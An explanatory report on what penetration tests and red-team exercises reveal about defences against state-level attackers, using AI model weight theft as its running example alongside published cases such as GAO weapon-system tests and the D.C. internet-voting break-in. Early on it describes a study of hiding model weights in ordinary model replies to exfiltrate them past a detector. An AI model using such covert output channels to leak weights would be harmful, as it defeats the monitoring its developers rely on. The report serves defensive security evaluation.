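# What penetration tests show about defences against state-level attackers

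## What is being tested, and against whom?

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system, or the organisation that runs it, by people who act as attackers would. A manager can see from a list which security measures the staff have installed, but the most direct way to find out whether a clever intruder can get around them is to let someone try. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of the leading AI companies, describes testers who look for failures nobody expected and chain small weaknesses together until they can do something serious, such as steal sensitive data.

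Some organisations hold things that a government might want to steal, and they want to use penetration tests to judge how well they would withstand a state-level attacker (a government's cyber or intelligence service, or a group working with its resources). This is hard because such an attacker has far more people, money and patience than the testing teams that companies normally hire.

When a company trains a large AI model, the weights, which are the numbers that training produces, are stored in a file on its servers. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, explains why a thief would target this file in particular. To rebuild the weights, a rival would need the computing power, training data and algorithmic improvements that went into them. RAND cited a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4. Someone who stole the file would need only the model's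 architecture (the structure that engineers fix before training), which they might be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model.

The file's large size gives the company only limited protection. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who already controls the servers and hides pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary replies to customers. For a one-terabyte model on a busy service, the paper estimates that the attacker would need about a day to extract all the weights if nobody checks the replies, and more than 200 days against its proposed detector.

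### From contract to report

The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, a 2008 manual from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides a security assessment into planning, execution and post-execution. During planning, the company and the testers settle which assets are in scope, which threats matter and how long the work will take. They also write the rules of engagement, which limit what the testers may attack and how. The company with the weights file might name that file as the goal and permit fake emails to its staff, but forbid the testers to bribe an engineer or disturb paying customers.

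Execution usually starts outside the company, with testers searching public records for system names, internet addresses and technical contacts. They then probe the company's machines to see which ones answer and what software they run. When they find a weakness, they use it to get in, then try to move from an ordinary user's account to an administrator's, which is called privilege escalation. Lazarus Alliance's *What Is NIST Special Publication 800-115*, a compliance firm's summary of the manual, describes a loop in which discovery leads to attack and attack leads back to discovery. At the company in the example, the testers might get into a forgotten trial server, find a password in an old script there, and discover that the password also opens a machine with access to the weights.

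Some tests begin inside the network, using an account the company provides, to show what a dishonest employee or an intruder past the outer defences could do. When the same people run both internal and external tests, NIST advises them to do the external test first. Otherwise they would begin it with knowledge of the network that a real outsider lacks, which would make the test less useful.

Testers also stop earlier than thieves do. They may stop once they have a certain level of access, or once they could clearly do some kind of damage next, to show the danger without doing the damage. They then look for the root causes of what they found and write a report that ranks the flaws by severity, describes the attack routes that worked and recommends fixes. The company fixes what it can, and the testers often return to test again.

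### Scans, penetration tests and red teams

Firms sell several services under similar names, and buyers easily confuse them. A vulnerability scan is a mostly automated check of machines for known flaws. *Penetration Testing vs Vulnerability Scanning*, by Redscan, a firm that sells security tests, estimates that a scan takes a few hours for a small or medium-sized business. A scan has no particular target, doesn't need to be secret, and produces a long list of possible weaknesses, machine by machine.

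A penetration test in the narrow sense aims to find all the flaws within an agreed scope. SANS, a security-training organisation, expects the testers to verify each flaw themselves, so that the report contains no false alarms. That takes manual work, and Evolve Security's *Pentester Perspective* puts the average test at about two weeks (again a seller's figure, and the firm adds that there is no fixed rule). The defenders typically know the test is under way. PwC's *Red teaming and penetration testing* counts this as an advantage, because testers who don't have to hide can put all their effort into finding flaws.

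A red team pursues a single goal, such as "copy the weights file", by any route the rules permit. Its members may write new attack software or trick employees into giving up passwords. According to Evolve Security, a test can last several months. The defenders usually get no warning, partly to test whether they notice. Senior management knows, and some organisations appoint a trusted third party who can tell the security staff whether the intruders are real before they launch a full response. Testers who want to stay unseen have to work slowly, and SANS accepts that a red team may miss flaws as a result. According to NIST, covert testers normally exploit the most basic weaknesses they can find. They need only one easy route, so the company may not learn about harder ones from their report.

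Threat-led tests add intelligence about named attackers to the red team's method. Analysts first study how a particular group has worked against similar targets, and the testers then copy that group's methods. NIST mentions this only briefly, as a special case in which the organisation must acquire and model data on the threat. Banking supervisors have since built schemes around it, including the Bank of England's CBEST and the European Central Bank's TIBER-EU. These tests are as secret as other red-team exercises but take longer, because the intelligence work is added to the months of red teaming. The term is used loosely. PwC describes any red-team campaign as a threat-led penetration test, so a buyer who sees that label should probably ask whose methods the team will copy and how it knows them.

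People also use "penetration test" for red-team and threat-led exercises, since these too are attacks carried out with permission. This wider sense is the useful one for a company worried about states, because a foreign intelligence service wants particular information and has no interest in finding every flaw in the company's defences.

### Break-ins and holds

Calling a penetration test "successful" is ambiguous. If the red team copies the weights file, the testers have succeeded and the defenders have failed, but an executive who hears that "the penetration test was successful" may well take it as good news about the company's security. "Failed test" is ambiguous in the same way, and to a project manager either phrase might only mean that the work did or did not finish on schedule. Even careful authors leave the reader to work out the meaning. Brundage and colleagues, for example, write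 of a simulated attack that "may fail", where failure would be a good result for the defenders.

In this report, a break-in means that the testers reached their goal, and a hold means that they did not reach it within the time and rules they were given. The definition mentions the time and rules because a test also counts as a hold if the team was close to its goal when time ran out.

The result then depends on how the contract words the goal. Suppose the company has installed the detector that Rinberg and colleagues propose, and a red team with three months takes control of the servers in its first week. If the goal is to get a complete copy of the weights out of the company, and the team has to smuggle it out through the model's replies without tripping the detector, the defence holds, because the copying alone would take more than 200 days. If the goal is to control a server that holds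 the weights, the same events count as a break-in. Either wording is acceptable, but the company has to choose one before the test starts, or it will be tempted to choose after seeing the result.

### How strong is the attacker?

"State-level" covers a wide range of attackers. People in AI security now commonly use the scale from RAND's 2024 report, which has five classes of attacker by operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each security level is meant to stop the attacker class with the same number. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints the definitions in full.

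| Attacker class | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Wording of the matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | 1, with limited expertise | several days | up to $1,000 | SL1 "can likely thwart" |
| OC2: professional opportunists | 1, broadly capable | several weeks | up to $10,000 | SL2 "can likely thwart most" |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | 10 experienced professionals | several months | up to $1 million | SL3 "can likely thwart" |
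| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | a year | up to $10 million | SL4 "can likely thwart most" |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | years | up to $1 billion | SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" |

The numbers are rough upper limits. RAND's researchers drew up the classes with the help of experts and treat them as thresholds along a continuum. They deliberately combined skill, headcount, money, infrastructure and prior access into a single scale. OC3 therefore groups syndicates with insiders such as a disgruntled senior researcher, who has far fewer resources but may already have access to the weights. The budgets cover only the specific operation, but an OC5 attacker also starts with infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades,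 legal cover, and the power to intercept communications.

OC4 and OC5 operations differ largely in how much priority the attacker gives them, so the same intelligence service can appear in both classes. RAND credits the top cyber-capable nations with more than 100 OC4 operations a year each, and reserves OC5 for the handful of operations they care about most. To place its attacker on the scale, the company with the weights file therefore has to guess how badly a country wants the file, as well as name the country.

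RAND's five-tier scale is still in use. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats it as an existing way to distinguish adversaries, but notes that work on the attackers remains scattered.

In the last column of the table, the wording changes from "can likely thwart" at SL1 to SL4 to "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" at SL5, which is the exact phrase in the 2024 RAND report's definitions. The SL5 wording is weaker because "plausibly" replaces "likely", and because it describes what could be claimed about the system rather than how the system performs. A company could meet that wording and still lose its weights to an OC5 operation without anyone having made a false claim. The weaker wording fits what RAND heard in its interviews. Some experts thought the measures on RAND's list for SL3 would already stop every attacker, while others thought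 no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND itself judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

The qualification is easily lost. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) defines SL5 as a posture that "could plausibly thwart" such operations, omitting "be claimed to" and "most". The document is a preliminary draft from a task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

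Even "can likely thwart most" is a weaker assurance than it seems, because a valuable file will attract more than one attempt. If each OC4 operation had, say, a 10% chance of reaching the weights, independently of the others, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one of ten succeeded.

Each level is defined by which attackers would fail. RAND also gives a benchmark list of security measures for each level, but warns that the lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Testing is one way to check whether the measures would stop those attackers, and the lists require more of it at higher levels. External reviews are mandatory from SL2. SL3 calls for an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code. SL4 requires testers who have experience with intelligence agencies, and SL5 adds a search for zero-days, which are flaws that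 have no fix because the software's maker does not know about them.

### Why the two results weigh differently

In an appendix on what AI auditors can learn from other fields, Brundage and colleagues briefly describe the central difficulty, making three separate claims.

If testers find and exploit a flaw easily, the defences are unlikely to withstand real attackers who bring "similar expertise and effort". For example, if a small team copies a company's model weights in two weeks using a password found in an old script, real thieves of the same quality could probably do it too. Each class of attacker on RAND's scale by definition has the capacities of the classes below it, so a company that falls to a team of roughly OC3 strength has no good reason to expect to do better against OC4. The claim covers only easy break-ins, not ones that took rare luck or depended on help from the company.

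They say of a hold that "the converse is not necessarily true". Even if a realistic simulation of state-level skill fails, a real state might succeed. The claim therefore applies to very good testers as well as cheap ones. Though people sometimes read more into it, it denies only that a hold proves the company safe from a state. A hold may still be some evidence of safety, and how much would depend on who attacked, for how long and under what rules.

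The remaining claim is that stronger attackers are "correspondingly more difficult and expensive" to simulate. This isn't logically necessary, but if it were false, the company could escape much of its difficulty by hiring a team as strong as the service it fears. The table suggests why such a team is hard to hire. Ten professionals for several months would be a large but plausible contract, whereas no testing firm is likely to offer a thousand people, years ahead of public knowledge, for several years. Brundage and colleagues give no figures for the claim, and they present all three claims as lessons from practice, without data.

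## What does it show when the testers get in?

The claim that an easy break-in exposes weak defences depends on a short argument with four premises:

1. The testers reached their goal, so a path to it existed.
2. The path will still be open when a real attacker arrives.
3. The real attacker has at least the skill, access and time that the testers used.
4. Anything that would have stopped the real attacker on that path had a fair chance to stop the testers.

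If all of these are true, the real attacker could take the same path, and the defence is weak against that attacker. But the attacker wouldn't necessarily take it. Thieves as good as the testers might search in other places and never open the old script that contains the password. This caveat matters less when the path was easy to find.

The argument then extends to stronger attackers, provided they are stronger in every respect the path requires. A company's engineer has a badge that a foreign intelligence service may lack, so a break-in that started at an engineer's desk is weak evidence that a service with nobody inside could do the same. A state may also avoid a path it could take, for example because the victim would notice the theft at once and the state wants to keep it secret.

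A successful break-in by an elite team doesn't by itself show that weaker attackers could get in. If the team needed three months and a zero-day to reach the weights, the company has learned very little about ordinary criminals, but if the team only had to guess a password, almost anyone could have done the same. Testers should therefore state in their report the weakest attacker who could have taken the same route.

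Testers can prove that a path existed by producing the file they copied. The rest of the argument can go wrong more easily.

### Did the testers have too much help?

US military testers found critical flaws in nearly every major weapon system under development that they tested between 2012 and 2017, according to *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. GAO's auditors read test reports on selected systems and did no hacking themselves. They also interviewed the military's test organisations, the National Security Agency (NSA) and nine programme offices, which manage the development of particular weapons. They chose the nine offices deliberately, and they did not name the weapons for reasons of secrecy, so outsiders can't check the details.

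The Department of Defense sorts attackers into four tiers: nascent, limited, moderate and advanced. Advanced attackers run complex, long-term operations and are the closest match to a state-level attacker. The testers mostly used nascent to moderate tools and techniques, and these were enough to get in. A two-person team got into one system in an hour and had full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. One team made a message appear on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. Several programmes had installed commercial or open-source software without changing the default password, which the testers looked up on the internet.

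If testers can get into a system with methods like these, a state presumably could too, but some programme officials dismissed the results as unrealistic. Officials from one programme told GAO that the testers had more information and access than an adversary would have, and officials from another objected that the testers had asked for design details. The test organisations and the NSA replied that testers have limits on time and money that real adversaries don't, and that the extra information partly makes up for those limits.

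The officials' objection is sound when the testers needed the help to get in and the attacker of concern could not have obtained it. Suppose the testers found a flaw only because the programme office gave them secret design documents. Their success would be poor evidence of what a criminal gang could do, but better evidence of what a foreign service that may have stolen the same documents could do. Physical access can matter in the same way. One weapon system in the review kept out remote attackers but not insiders or people who could get physically close, such as a visitor touring a ship. An official who has good reason to worry only about remote attackers could set the insider result aside.

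The objection that the testers had help is an excuse when they could have got in the same way without it. For example, an attacker can look up a default password without design documents. The objection also ignores the testers' handicaps. Most of the tests lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with the system. In another case, the weapon relied on the contractor's corporate network, which the testers were not allowed to attack.

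Some officials' confidence had little to do with test results. Many officials told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose programmes had never had a cybersecurity test. When the auditors asked for evidence, officials at one agency listed the security controls they had installed. Testers had repeatedly defeated controls of this kind when they were badly implemented. One system restricted each user's access according to their role, but it sent its internal messages unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password.

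### Would defenders have caught a real intruder?

A break-in is weaker evidence if nobody was on guard, or if the testers carried on after an alarm that would have ended a real attack. At least one of the weapon tests took place in a laboratory, where the testers had to simulate the system's outside communications. A break-in there would not show how operators in the field would respond.

In other weapon tests, operators were on duty and often noticed nothing. One test team worked for several weeks undetected. Another was deliberately "noisy", and the operators still missed it. One intrusion alarm was correctly showing red, but the operators ignored it because it was always red. When a team rebooted a system to imitate an attack, the operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal. In one test the operators did spot the testers and tried to block them, but the testers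 easily got around the block.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs exercises called SILENTSHIELD that test defenders on ordinary working days. Its red team attacks a government organisation for months without warning the security staff, then works with them to fix what went wrong. In 2024 CISA published an account of an exercise against a large, unnamed federal organisation.

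The exercise began in early 2023 and lasted about eight months. The team entered a part of the network that ran the Solaris operating system by exploiting a known flaw in a web server, which the organisation had left unpatched for three months. The team promptly reported the flaw to its trusted contacts in the organisation, who took more than two weeks to install the available patch. About two weeks after the team got in, someone published working attack code for the flaw. CISA found that an unknown third party had exploited the flaw, though it is unclear from the account whether this happened at the same organisation.

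The team recovered a scrambled password from an old backup file, cracked it with a common word list, and eventually controlled all the Solaris machines. It could not get from there into the Windows network because it had no working passwords for it. Meanwhile, it sent fake emails to staff who regularly dealt with the public, and one of them ran the program that let the team in. The team then found a password list that a former employee had left on an open file share. Two of the accounts on the list had very broad powers, and nobody had changed their passwords in over eight years. The team used these accounts to take over the whole Windows network, including its most sensitive servers, and then reached a machine at a partner organisation.

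After five months, the security staff did not appear to be investigating, and the team told them what it had done. The two sides worked together on detection for the remaining three months.

CISA writes that the defenders did not detect the team during the first phase, but it also reports that security software caught and quarantined several of the team's tools, including the program in the fake email. The staff did not always read the alerts. System administrators had spent weeks looking into odd behaviour on the Solaris machines without telling the security staff. The testers could see the administrators investigating, so they reinstalled their software under a different file path and carried on.

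Nothing the administrators did would have stopped a real intruder from moving the software as the testers did, so it would have been a mistake to end the exercise at that point and rule that the defences had held, as a strict referee might have done. Testers should count detection against themselves only if it would have led the defenders to remove a real intruder.

Although the account describes the first phase as a simulation of nation-state operations, the team got in with only a known flaw, a few emails, and passwords that were weak or easy to find. Staying hidden took more skill. The team used more than seven kinds of remote-control software, each with a different trace on the network, so that finding one would not expose the others. But after reaching its first goals, the team began to imitate less sophisticated attackers to attract attention, and the security staff still had not opened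 an investigation by the end of the five months. Attackers well below state level could probably have done much of the same damage.

### Is the path still open?

The argument fails most simply if the owner has since fixed the flaw. The testers attacked weapon systems that were still under development, and GAO warns that flaws found then may be gone by the time a weapon enters service. But one programme had corrected only 1 of the 20 flaws from an earlier assessment, and the next team used the same flaws to take control. The officials said they had a solution but had not put it in place, and blamed an error by the contractor. A retest is the only good way to find out whether a flaw remains.

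Even a complete repair may leave other paths open, as happened with an internet voting system in Washington, D.C. In 2010 the District planned to let overseas voters return ballots through a website. Before the November election it held a mock election and invited the public to attack the system. Wolchok, Wustrow and colleagues (2012) describe their University of Michigan team's attack in *Attacking the Washington, D.C. Internet Voting System*.

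After a few hours of reading the source code, the team found a mistake in a single line. When a voter uploaded a ballot, the server copied the ending of the file's name (the part after the dot) into a command and ran it. The programmers had put the name inside double quotation marks, which do not stop the server from running a command hidden inside them. The team could make the server do almost anything by choosing the right file names.

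Within 48 hours of the system going live, the team had nearly complete control. It replaced every vote and worked out how almost everyone had voted. It also found a 937-page file of letters containing voters' login details for the real election. It made the website play the university's fight song to each person who voted. The intrusion detection system could not read the encrypted connections that carried the attack, so it raised no alarm. Officials took the system down about 36 hours after the team had finished, when someone on a mailing list asked what the song was. They dropped online ballot return for the November election.

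Some observers thought this team also had an unrealistic advantage, in this case access to the source code. Wolchok and colleagues reply that a motivated attacker could get the code by bribing or coercing a developer or hacking a developer's computer. An attacker would not have needed to do so here, because the District had built the system as an open-source project and anyone could download the code.

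Using single quotation marks would have blocked this attack. The officials could have made that change, repeated the attack to confirm that it failed, and opened the site to voters. But the team had also found an independent way into the network. It logged in to a terminal server, a device for managing other equipment remotely, using the default password from the online manual, and then captured the passwords for several switches and routers. The officials later explained that this equipment only shared a building with the voting trial, but they planned to use it in the District's core network, which real votes would have crossed. The team also noticed other flaws that it did not need to use. Halderman, one of its members, wrote that without the file-name mistake he was "confident that we would have found another way". That is only his opinion, but the break-in through the terminal server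 makes it easy to believe.

A break-in can therefore still be evidence that a system is weak after the flaw has been fixed. An attacker needs only another path of similar difficulty, and the flaw the testers used is evidence that the builders made mistakes of that kind. This is the objection to "penetrate and patch", the practice of attacking a system, fixing whatever flaws are found and treating the result as secure. The objection goes back to the 1970s evaluations of Multics, an early time-sharing operating system. *Internet Attacks*, a 2001 policy paper, describes penetrate and patch as the way most software was then tested for security, and argues that software is so complex that exploitable bugs are virtually certain. Wolchok and colleagues accept the practice for ordinary home and business software but not for elections, where the consequences of failure are too severe.

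The flaws that testers list also tend to be the easy ones, and GAO reports that testers generally find more when they have longer. A company that fixes everything on the list has removed the flaws that were easiest for those particular testers. This is worth doing because the next attacker has to take a harder route, but the company doesn't learn how much harder that route is.

*Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) offers a proof that the flaws across all possible software are infinite, but allows that somebody may find and fix every flaw in a particular well-engineered program. That is easier to imagine for a small program than for a company's whole network, where removing whole classes of weakness probably helps more than patching individual flaws. After the SILENTSHIELD exercise, the organisation rebuilt clusters of servers from scratch and deleted over 30 percent of its service accounts, which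 are logins for programs rather than people. Changes like these can close paths that the testers never tried.

### Can break-ins rank defences?

Suppose a ministry sends the same red team against ten organisations and the team gets into all of them. The ministry has learned that all ten are weak against attackers of that strength, but not which is the weakest or where its money would do the most good. An organisation might spend a year making itself ten times harder to attack and still get the same result in the next test.

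Something like this happened with the weapon systems, where nearly all the programmes had critical flaws. The published results from civilian organisations have the same problem. In another advisory, CISA (2024) describes a red team that attacked an organisation in a critical infrastructure sector and reached a screen from which operators control industrial equipment. That exercise and SILENTSHIELD both ended in break-ins, and the results alone give no idea which organisation had defended itself better. (Published cases may also exaggerate how often testers get in, since an agency that writes advisories to teach lessons has more to write about after a break-in.)

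If testers get into every system, that result alone doesn't show which systems are better defended. A ministry could send weaker testers, but the weapon tests suggest that this may not be enough, since those testers were already using fairly simple methods. The ministry would learn more by comparing details such as where the testers had to start, how far they got and whether anyone noticed. The weapon that kept out remote attackers but not insiders was better defended than one that kept out neither, although testers got into both.

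A defence test official told GAO that the time a break-in takes is not a useful measure, because an adversary who can spend months or years on a target won't care whether a password takes a few hours or a few days to break.

Some decisions don't require a ranking. A single break-in was enough for officials in Washington, D.C., to decide whether to open one system to voters a few days later.

### Weak systems that nobody attacks

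When testers get in, they show that an attacker could too, but not that one will try. Attackers seem to leave most known flaws alone. *Vulnerability Abundance* reports that by the end of 2025 the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws listed 1,484 of the more than 200,000 published flaws, less than 0.75 percent. The catalogue leaves out attacks that nobody noticed, so the true share is probably higher. But *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) reports that attackers actively exploit only a fraction of flaws even after researchers correct for such gaps.

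Florêncio and Herley try to explain this in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). They argue that people can be safer than their worst habit suggests, because an attacker who goes after internet users in bulk has to pay for the whole campaign. Some people protect a bank account with their dog's name, and an attacker could get into some of those accounts, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

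Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, states the condition more exactly. An attacker who wants money needs

E[G] − C > 0

where E[G] is the average gain per attack, counting the attacks that fail, and C is the average cost. The cost includes finding suitable victims and turning access into money, and either can ruin the business. A stolen bank password, for instance, is of little use without someone to move the money before the bank reverses the transfer.

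Finding victims is hard when few people are worth attacking. Let *d* be the fraction of the population that would yield a profit, and *T* the fraction of attacks that must pay off for the attacker to break even. The attacker can't see who is profitable and must rely on an outward sign, such as address or occupation. When *d* is small, that sign must be about *T/d* times more common among profitable victims than among everyone else. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and one attack in 20 must pay off, *T/d* is 0.05 divided by 0.0001, or 500. Herley's figures for mammograms imply that a positive result is only about 14.5 times more common among women who have cancer than among women who don't. An attacker with a sign no better than that would have to leave most of the profitable victims alone.

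New exploits also cost a lot to develop before they earn attackers anything. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) argues that attackers therefore put off developing them.

A break-in by testers is evidence about how likely an attacker would be to get in. Expected loss is roughly that chance multiplied by the chance that someone attacks and by the damage they would do. A small firm with very weak passwords and nothing worth selling might therefore accept the testers' findings and still reasonably decide to spend very little.

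Such a decision can go out of date. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) similarly calculates an attacker's return as the profit from each victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and writing the exploit. Tailoring an attack to each victim has traditionally taken too much human labour to be profitable on a large scale. If language models can do that work cheaply, criminals may attack people and firms they used to ignore.

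Herley's economic argument is much less reassuring for an organisation that holds something a government wants. It concerns attackers who need to make a profit, and he accepts that in high-assurance settings it is still right to assume an attacker who keeps trying until something works. A state that wants a particular company's model weights does not have to search a population for victims, and it can use the weights itself instead of finding a buyer. According to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, even criminals need value to be visible and concentrated in a few targets if they are to put effort into each victim. The leading AI companies fit that description closely, so one whose testers get in should assume that someone else will try.

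## What does it show when the testers do not get in?

Suppose the AI company hires a good red team for three months and the team never reaches the weights file. The test report will usually read much the same whether the defences could stop a state or only these testers. It therefore gives little support to the claim managers would like to make to customers, and perhaps to their own government, that the file is safe from foreign intelligence services.

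### Can anyone observe that a system is secure?

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, divides the ways of protecting an asset into those that will prevent a bad outcome and those that won't. He argues that a single theft puts a system in the second group, but no observation can put one in the first, because a theft that hasn't happened yet may still happen. When he wrote the paper, he had used a six-letter lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that doesn't show that the password was good.

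The argument also makes claims of insecurity impossible to refute. In a 2017 interview, *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness*, Herley imagines someone who says that the best security people have examined their computer and called it impenetrable. If Herley replies that it is insecure anyway, the owner cannot prove him wrong. A consultant can therefore say, every time testers fail to get in, that the company needs one more product to be secure, and no later failure will refute this. Herley's main complaint is that lists of security measures only get longer, because new evidence can justify adding a measure but can never show that one was unnecessary.

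He assumes that people recognise a bad outcome when it happens. That is reasonable for an emptied bank account, but much less so for a copied file, because the original is still there. A company may have no sign that a state copied its model weights two years ago. Years without a known theft are therefore weak evidence that its defences work, and even a real theft may not correct its opinion of them, because it may go unnoticed.

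Software testers have long had a version of this problem. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. One of his examples was a machine that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. Trying all 2^54 possible pairs would have taken more than 10,000 years at the speed of computers then. Dijkstra preferred to prove mathematically that a program meets its specification.

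Proof helps less with security, because the specification would have to rule out everything an attacker might do, and nobody has a complete list. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) gives the example of seL4, a small operating-system core. Its developers wrote about 8,700 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof, and proved that it would not leak information between programs. Four years later, researchers published the Spectre attack, which exploits the way processors run ahead of a program by guessing what it will do next. The guesses cause slight differences in timing that an attacker can measure to work out secret data. *How to Solve Cybersecurity Once and For All* (Böhme, 2025) explains that code that handles secrets has to take exactly the same time whatever the secret is, a requirement the proof did not include.

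*Towards a Science of Trust* (2015) concludes that "every security claim has a lifetime". If testers fail to get into a company's systems in March, the result shows only that its defences held against the methods the testers knew at that time.

### Which claims can a test support?

Herley says his argument applies to claims with no end date. The claim that someone will steal the weights can never be proved wrong unless it includes a deadline, such as 30 June. He also accepts claims that state their conditions precisely, but not "given a sufficiently motivated attacker", because anyone defending such a claim can reply that the attacker was not motivated enough.

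"Our weights are secure against nation states" is therefore a poor claim to test. A better one would be "ten experienced professionals with $1 million, starting from outside and without help from our staff, will not copy the weights file within six months." This version specifies the attacker, the goal and the period, and the company could hire roughly such a team to test it. The claim is false if the team copies the file and gains some support if it doesn't, although another team of the same size might succeed.

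How much a failed break-in supports the claim that a state can't get in depends on how hard the test was to pass. *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (Herley and van Oorschot, 2017) reviews what security research could learn from the philosophy of science, and argues that the most trust should go to claims that have survived serious attempts to refute them. It draws on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test, which a claim would be unlikely to pass if it were false. An automated scan for known flaws is not a severe test of the claim that a state can't get in, because plenty of systems that a state could enter would pass it.

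Herley and van Oorschot mostly follow Karl Popper's view of science. Popper refused to say even that people may tentatively accept a theory that has survived severe tests. They note that many later philosophers and working scientists found this unsatisfactory. A security manager probably would too, since someone has to decide whether to put the file on the server.

A claim can specify an attacker, a goal and a period and still be impossible to test directly. One example is "A top-priority operation by a leading cyber power would not obtain the weights within three years", because the company cannot hire that attacker. It can only test a weaker claim about testers it can hire, then use the result to argue that the state would fail too. That argument needs an assumption about how the testers compare with the state, and the testers' failure to get in does not support that assumption.

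Security guarantees usually fail because one of their assumptions is false. Böhme describes a study of two computer architectures with formal proofs of security. The researchers found nine assumptions that the proofs relied on, such as that protected software never touches unprotected memory, and showed how to exploit every one. Herley and van Oorschot still see value in a proof, because it focuses doubt on the assumptions. A test report can do something similar if it lists what the testers did not try. A reader who learns that the team never approached an employee or targeted the company's suppliers knows to examine those areas next.

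Böhme also discusses what he calls an economic guarantee. A company that runs a bug bounty programme offers to pay anyone who reports a flaw. If it offers a large sum and nobody claims it, he argues, the system is at least as secure as the price suggests. This seems right for people who would sell a flaw to the company, but an intelligence service that finds one has good reason to keep it secret. Böhme doesn't treat the absence of reports as conclusive. He recommends attacking the system repeatedly, and fixing both any flaw this reveals and the method that failed to catch it.

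### How much should a hold change the company's mind?

The answer depends mainly on the test's power, the probability that the testers break in if the system would fall to the attacker of concern. Suppose the company's advisers think, before the test, that the system has a 20% chance of withstanding the state. Suppose also that any system that withstands the state will withstand the testers.

It helps to imagine 100 companies in this position. Twenty have systems that would withstand the state, and 80 have systems that would not. Testers with a power of 0.9 get into 72 of the 80 weak systems and miss 8. They get into none of the 20 strong ones. That makes 28 holds, of which 20 are at strong companies, so a company that sees a hold can now put its chance of being strong at 20/28, or 71%. In general,

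P(strong | hold) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − power))

| Power of the test | Weak systems that hold | All holds out of 100 | Chance that a system that held is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8 | 28 | 71% |
| 0.3 | 56 | 76 | 26% |
| 0.05 | 76 | 96 | 21% |

In the bottom row, 96 of the 100 companies get a hold and learn almost nothing from it. When an ordinary commercial team stands in for a major intelligence service, the test's power is probably nearer the bottom of the table than the top, because the team has much less time, money and freedom. For one hold to raise the chance from 20% to 50%, the test would need a power of 0.75. Raising it to 90% would take a power of about 0.97.

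The starting figure also matters. With a power of 0.9, someone who started at 5% should move to 34% after a hold, and someone who started at 50% should move to 91%. Two directors with different starting figures can therefore reason correctly from the same report and still disagree about whether to go ahead.

Neither input is easy to find. Ligo, Kott and Linkov (2021), in *How to Measure Cyber Resilience of an Autonomous Agent*, describe a proposal to take the starting figure from experts and update it with measurements, but warn that experts tend to be overconfident and to stick too closely to the first number they hear. To estimate the power directly, an organisation would need to have the testers attack a set of systems known to be vulnerable to a state and count how many they got into. Few organisations could assemble such a set. Ligo and colleagues add that red-team exercises are typically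 one-off events that depend heavily on the team's skill, so their results don't allow statistical inference. The percentages above therefore help in reasoning about a hold, but a report shouldn't present them as measurements. Even without exact numbers, it is clear that a hold is strong evidence only if the testers would probably have got into a weak system.

### Would five tests be better than one?

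Five holds in a row are much stronger evidence than one if each team's blind spots are independent of the others'. Suppose each test has a power of 0.3. A weak system then has a 0.7 chance of surviving each test and about a 17% chance (0.7^5) of surviving all five. About 13 of the 80 weak systems would remain alongside the 20 strong ones, so a system that survived all five tests would have a 60% chance of being strong. Surviving ten such tests would raise that chance to about 90%.

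Now suppose that all the teams have identical blind spots. If the first team fails to break into a weak system, the other four will fail too, so the same 56 weak systems survive all five tests. The chance that a surviving system is strong is still 26%, and the company has paid for four more tests that could not have given it any new information.

Real teams fall somewhere in between. They often have similar training, use the same tools and work under similar contracts. If every contract forbids bribery, five teams are no better than one at finding out whether an engineer would take a bribe. Böhme reports a small example from Suricata, an open-source program that watches networks for intruders. People had fuzzed it for years, feeding it huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashed. Fuzzing never found a one-line mistake that made Suricata divide by zero, but someone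 reading the code carefully did.

Shared blind spots limit how much a company can learn from repeated tests. Suppose, as a mixed case, that 40% of weak systems have only weaknesses that no hired team would ever find, and that each team has an even chance of getting into any other weak system. The power of a single test is still 0.3. But after five teams have failed to get in, the chance that the system is strong is only 37%, and it can never rise above 38%, however many more teams the company hires. At that point the company would learn more from a different kind of test, such as one in which the testers read the source code, than from a similar sixth team.

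### The same sums for a break-in

If testers never get into strong systems, a break-in reduces the chance that the system is strong from 20% to 0%. This is the simple version of the previous section's argument, and it can fail when the testers have been given too much help.

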